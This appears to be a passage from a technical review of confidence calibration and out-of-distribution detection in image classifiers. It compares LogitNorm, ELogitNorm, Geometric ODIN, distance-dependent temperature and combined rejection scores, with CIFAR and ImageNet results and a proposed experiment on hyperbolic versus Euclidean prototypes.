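LogitNorm is better on both measures when the last column is included. Without that column, the results would look like a severe trade-off, far larger than the one in VOLTA. The initial error is almost certainly underconfidence. The logits of ID images have an average length of 1.48 on CIFAR-10, and with ten classes a logit vector of that length cannot give a confidence above 0.35 (own arithmetic), whereas the network's accuracy is 94.7%.

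LogitNorm improved detection because it left OOD images with much shorter logits than ID images. The lengths were 0.49 for SVHN images and 1.48 for ID images. Low confidence alone does not explain the improvement. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on the length of the logits, which shortened the logits to 1.74 for SVHN images and 1.90 for ID images, and the average AUROC fell to 73.27%.

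LogitNorm still has a cost, however: as Zhu and colleagues found, it makes the network's own mistakes harder to recognise.

#### A 2025 successor

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm squeezes the embeddings into a few directions, which hurts OOD scores other than MSP. They attribute this to the normalisation, because the length of the logits is nearly proportional to the embedding's distance from the origin. Their method, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the embedding's average distance to the boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes:

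$$D(e)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{\lvert z_k-z_j\rvert}{\lVert w_k-w_j\rVert}$$

Here k is the predicted class and $w_j$ is the weight vector of class j. The loss has no τ to tune.

On CIFAR-10, ELogitNorm raised the AUROC of MSP from 88.0% to 92.4% on near-OOD data and from 90.7% to 96.6% on far-OOD data, compared with ordinary training (recalculated from the individual datasets, because the printed averages don't match them). It also raised the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score, from 90.6% to 92.1% on near-OOD data and from 93.0% to 96.5% on far-OOD data. Ding and colleagues also report lower ECE.

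The gains were less consistent on the full ImageNet. With MSP, far-OOD AUROC was 85.23% for ordinary training, 91.54% for LogitNorm and 93.19% for ELogitNorm. On SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble the training classes, ordinary training was best at 72.09%, followed by ELogitNorm at 70.52% and LogitNorm at 67.50%.

### Calibrating without changing the OOD score

Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, built the separation into the network itself. Their method, Geometric ODIN, computes the logit of class k as

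$$z_k=\frac{\lVert e\rVert+\beta}{\alpha}\,\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where θ is the angle between the embedding e and the class's weight vector. Two small layers compute α and β for each image. After training, Tian and colleagues freeze the rest of the network and refit these two layers on held-out ID images by minimising NLL. The multiplier is positive and the same for every class, so the predicted class can't change.

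The OOD score leaves out α and β:

$$\lVert e\rVert\Bigl(\max_k\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert\cos\theta_k\Bigr)$$

Refitting α and β has no effect on AUROC. On CIFAR-10, Geometric ODIN had an ECE of 0.1%, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. It detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 92.31% and SVHN with 99.54%, while MSP on the ordinary network reached 88.93% and 93.66%.

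With CIFAR-100 as ID, calibration was again better (an ECE of 1.0% against 3.3%), and AUROC on SVHN rose from 77.37% to 95.77%. But on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD dataset, AUROC fell from 80.68% to 71.42%. The embedding's length caused this drop, since length alone reached only 60.70% and the factor in brackets reached 79.72%. Separating the two quantities keeps calibration from changing the OOD score, but it doesn't improve a score that detects OOD inputs poorly.

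### Lowering confidence away from the training data

Even a calibrated network can be very confident about an unfamiliar image, like the one at −3 in the worked example. Density-aware calibration makes the correction depend on how close the embedding is to the training data. One such method is Density-Softmax (Bui and Liu, 2023), which Ray and Srivastava describe as combining the softmax with a density function so that the probabilities become uniform far from the training data.

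A simple version raises the temperature T with distance. In the worked example, suppose T stays at 2.82 up to 1.5, the distance of the farthest ID image, and then grows by 2.82 for each further unit. The image at −3 gets a temperature of 7.05, which lowers its confidence from 0.945 to 0.757. The confidences of the ID images don't change, so the ECE stays at 0.8% (own arithmetic).

ID data alone can't determine how quickly confidence should fall with distance. A temperature that grew ten times as fast would fit the held-out ID images equally well, because none of them lies far enough out to be affected. The designer therefore has to assume a rate or estimate it from shifted images.

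Geometric ODIN has a related mechanism. Images that activate the network weakly have short embeddings, which tend to produce smaller logits and lower confidence. Tian and colleagues tested it on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption:

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE, clean (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE, corrupted (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE, clean (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.5 | 14.8 | 3.5 | 17.1 |
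| Temperature scaling | 0.3 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| SNGP | 1.8 | 9.0 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
| Geometric ODIN | 0.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 8.4 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminates calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the ECE is still 10.7% on corrupted ones, where accuracy drops from 96% to 70%. A temperature fitted on ID data is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on shifted data. The methods that account for how unfamiliar an input is do better, but their probabilities are still unreliable on corrupted images.

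### Errors that one temperature cannot correct

In the worked example, 40 images lie exactly on a prototype, and two of them are misclassified. As in complete neural collapse, neither confidence nor distance can distinguish these two from the other 38. Doing so requires a different embedding or an additional source of information.

A single temperature can also hide opposite errors in different classes. Suppose every prediction has a confidence of 0.90, but "leopard" is right 98% of the time and "tiger" only 82%. If the network predicts both equally often, its ECE is zero, and no temperature would improve it, but the tiger predictions are still overconfident by 8 points. Huang and colleagues make the general point in *h-calibration* that calibrating only the confidence of the predicted class is a weaker requirement than calibrating the whole set of probabilities.

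### When a system needs a single number

Some systems must either accept or reject each input, and should reject both OOD inputs and inputs they are likely to misclassify. The simplest rule uses two thresholds and rejects an input if its confidence is too low or its distance is too large. But ranking inputs by how much they need human review requires a single score.

SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), by Xia and Bouganis, is a method for this. According to Ray and Srivastava, it adds a second source of information to a softmax score and matches or outperforms MSP across various OOD datasets and architectures. A combination of this kind can take the form

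$$C=-(1-p)\bigl(1+e^{\,b(d-a)}\bigr)$$

where p is the confidence, d is the distance to the nearest prototype, and a and b are constants. For familiar images, d is well below a, the exponential is close to zero, and C ranks images almost exactly as p does. Beyond a, the second factor grows rapidly and pushes the score down.

With a = 2 and b = 3, the calibrated probabilities in the worked example give an AUROC of 0.80, the same as distance alone. The uncalibrated probabilities give 0.60. Their confidence for the image at −3 is so close to 1 that multiplying the difference from 1 by 21 still ranks the image as less likely to be OOD than most ID images (own calculation).

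The combined score therefore depends on the temperature again, which loses the main advantage of keeping the quantities separate. It also isn't a probability, so you can't tell from a score of −0.2 how often the classifier is right. Combining them also requires a compromise, because giving the distance more weight makes the system reject more images that are unusual but correctly classified.

### A fair test of hyperbolic and Euclidean classifiers

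Nobody has compared hyperbolic and Euclidean classifiers with the same hierarchy and the same calibration step. CIFAR-100 is a good place to start, because a Euclidean classifier can use the same distances between classes as a hyperbolic one. Five points can all be 2 apart in four dimensions, and 20 such groups can be arranged so that points in different groups are 4 apart. This takes 99 dimensions (own derivation), so both classifiers could use 128. With the same unsquared distances and the same γ, they would have the same maximum confidence.

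A convincing experiment would include the following:

1. Train the same network with hyperbolic and with Euclidean prototypes, each with the real hierarchy and with the classes shuffled among its positions. Comparing the four versions separates the effect of curvature from that of the hierarchy. An ordinary linear classifier serves as the baseline.
2. Keep the data, training length and projection layers the same. Try the same set of γ values for each geometry, and choose among them by NLL on held-out ID images.
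3. Fit the final temperature by the same procedure for every classifier, on ID images used for neither training nor testing.
4. Report accuracy, average confidence, NLL and ECE before and after scaling, with the error split into overconfidence and underconfidence. Repeat these measurements on corrupted images.
5. Test near-OOD and far-OOD datasets separately, without relying on resized images that might carry artefacts.
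6. Compare several OOD scores, including nearest-prototype distance, MSP, energy and nearest neighbours. Kasarla and colleagues left out Mahalanobis scores because these assume Euclidean features, but the experimenters could compute them from the features before the exponential map.
7. Measure separately how well each score distinguishes right from wrong answers on ID images.

If AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, an experiment needs about 17 runs per classifier for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the 5% significance level. With three runs per classifier, the usual number in this literature, the true difference would have to be about three points for the same chance of detection (own calculation). Many published differences between geometries are smaller than that.

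One could test the reported trade-off by checking whether the classifiers with the best AUROC are also the most overconfident, both before and after temperature scaling. If the association appeared only before scaling, adjusting a single parameter would be enough to remove it. If it persisted after scaling, and all the classifiers used the same training and features, the claim would have its first solid support.
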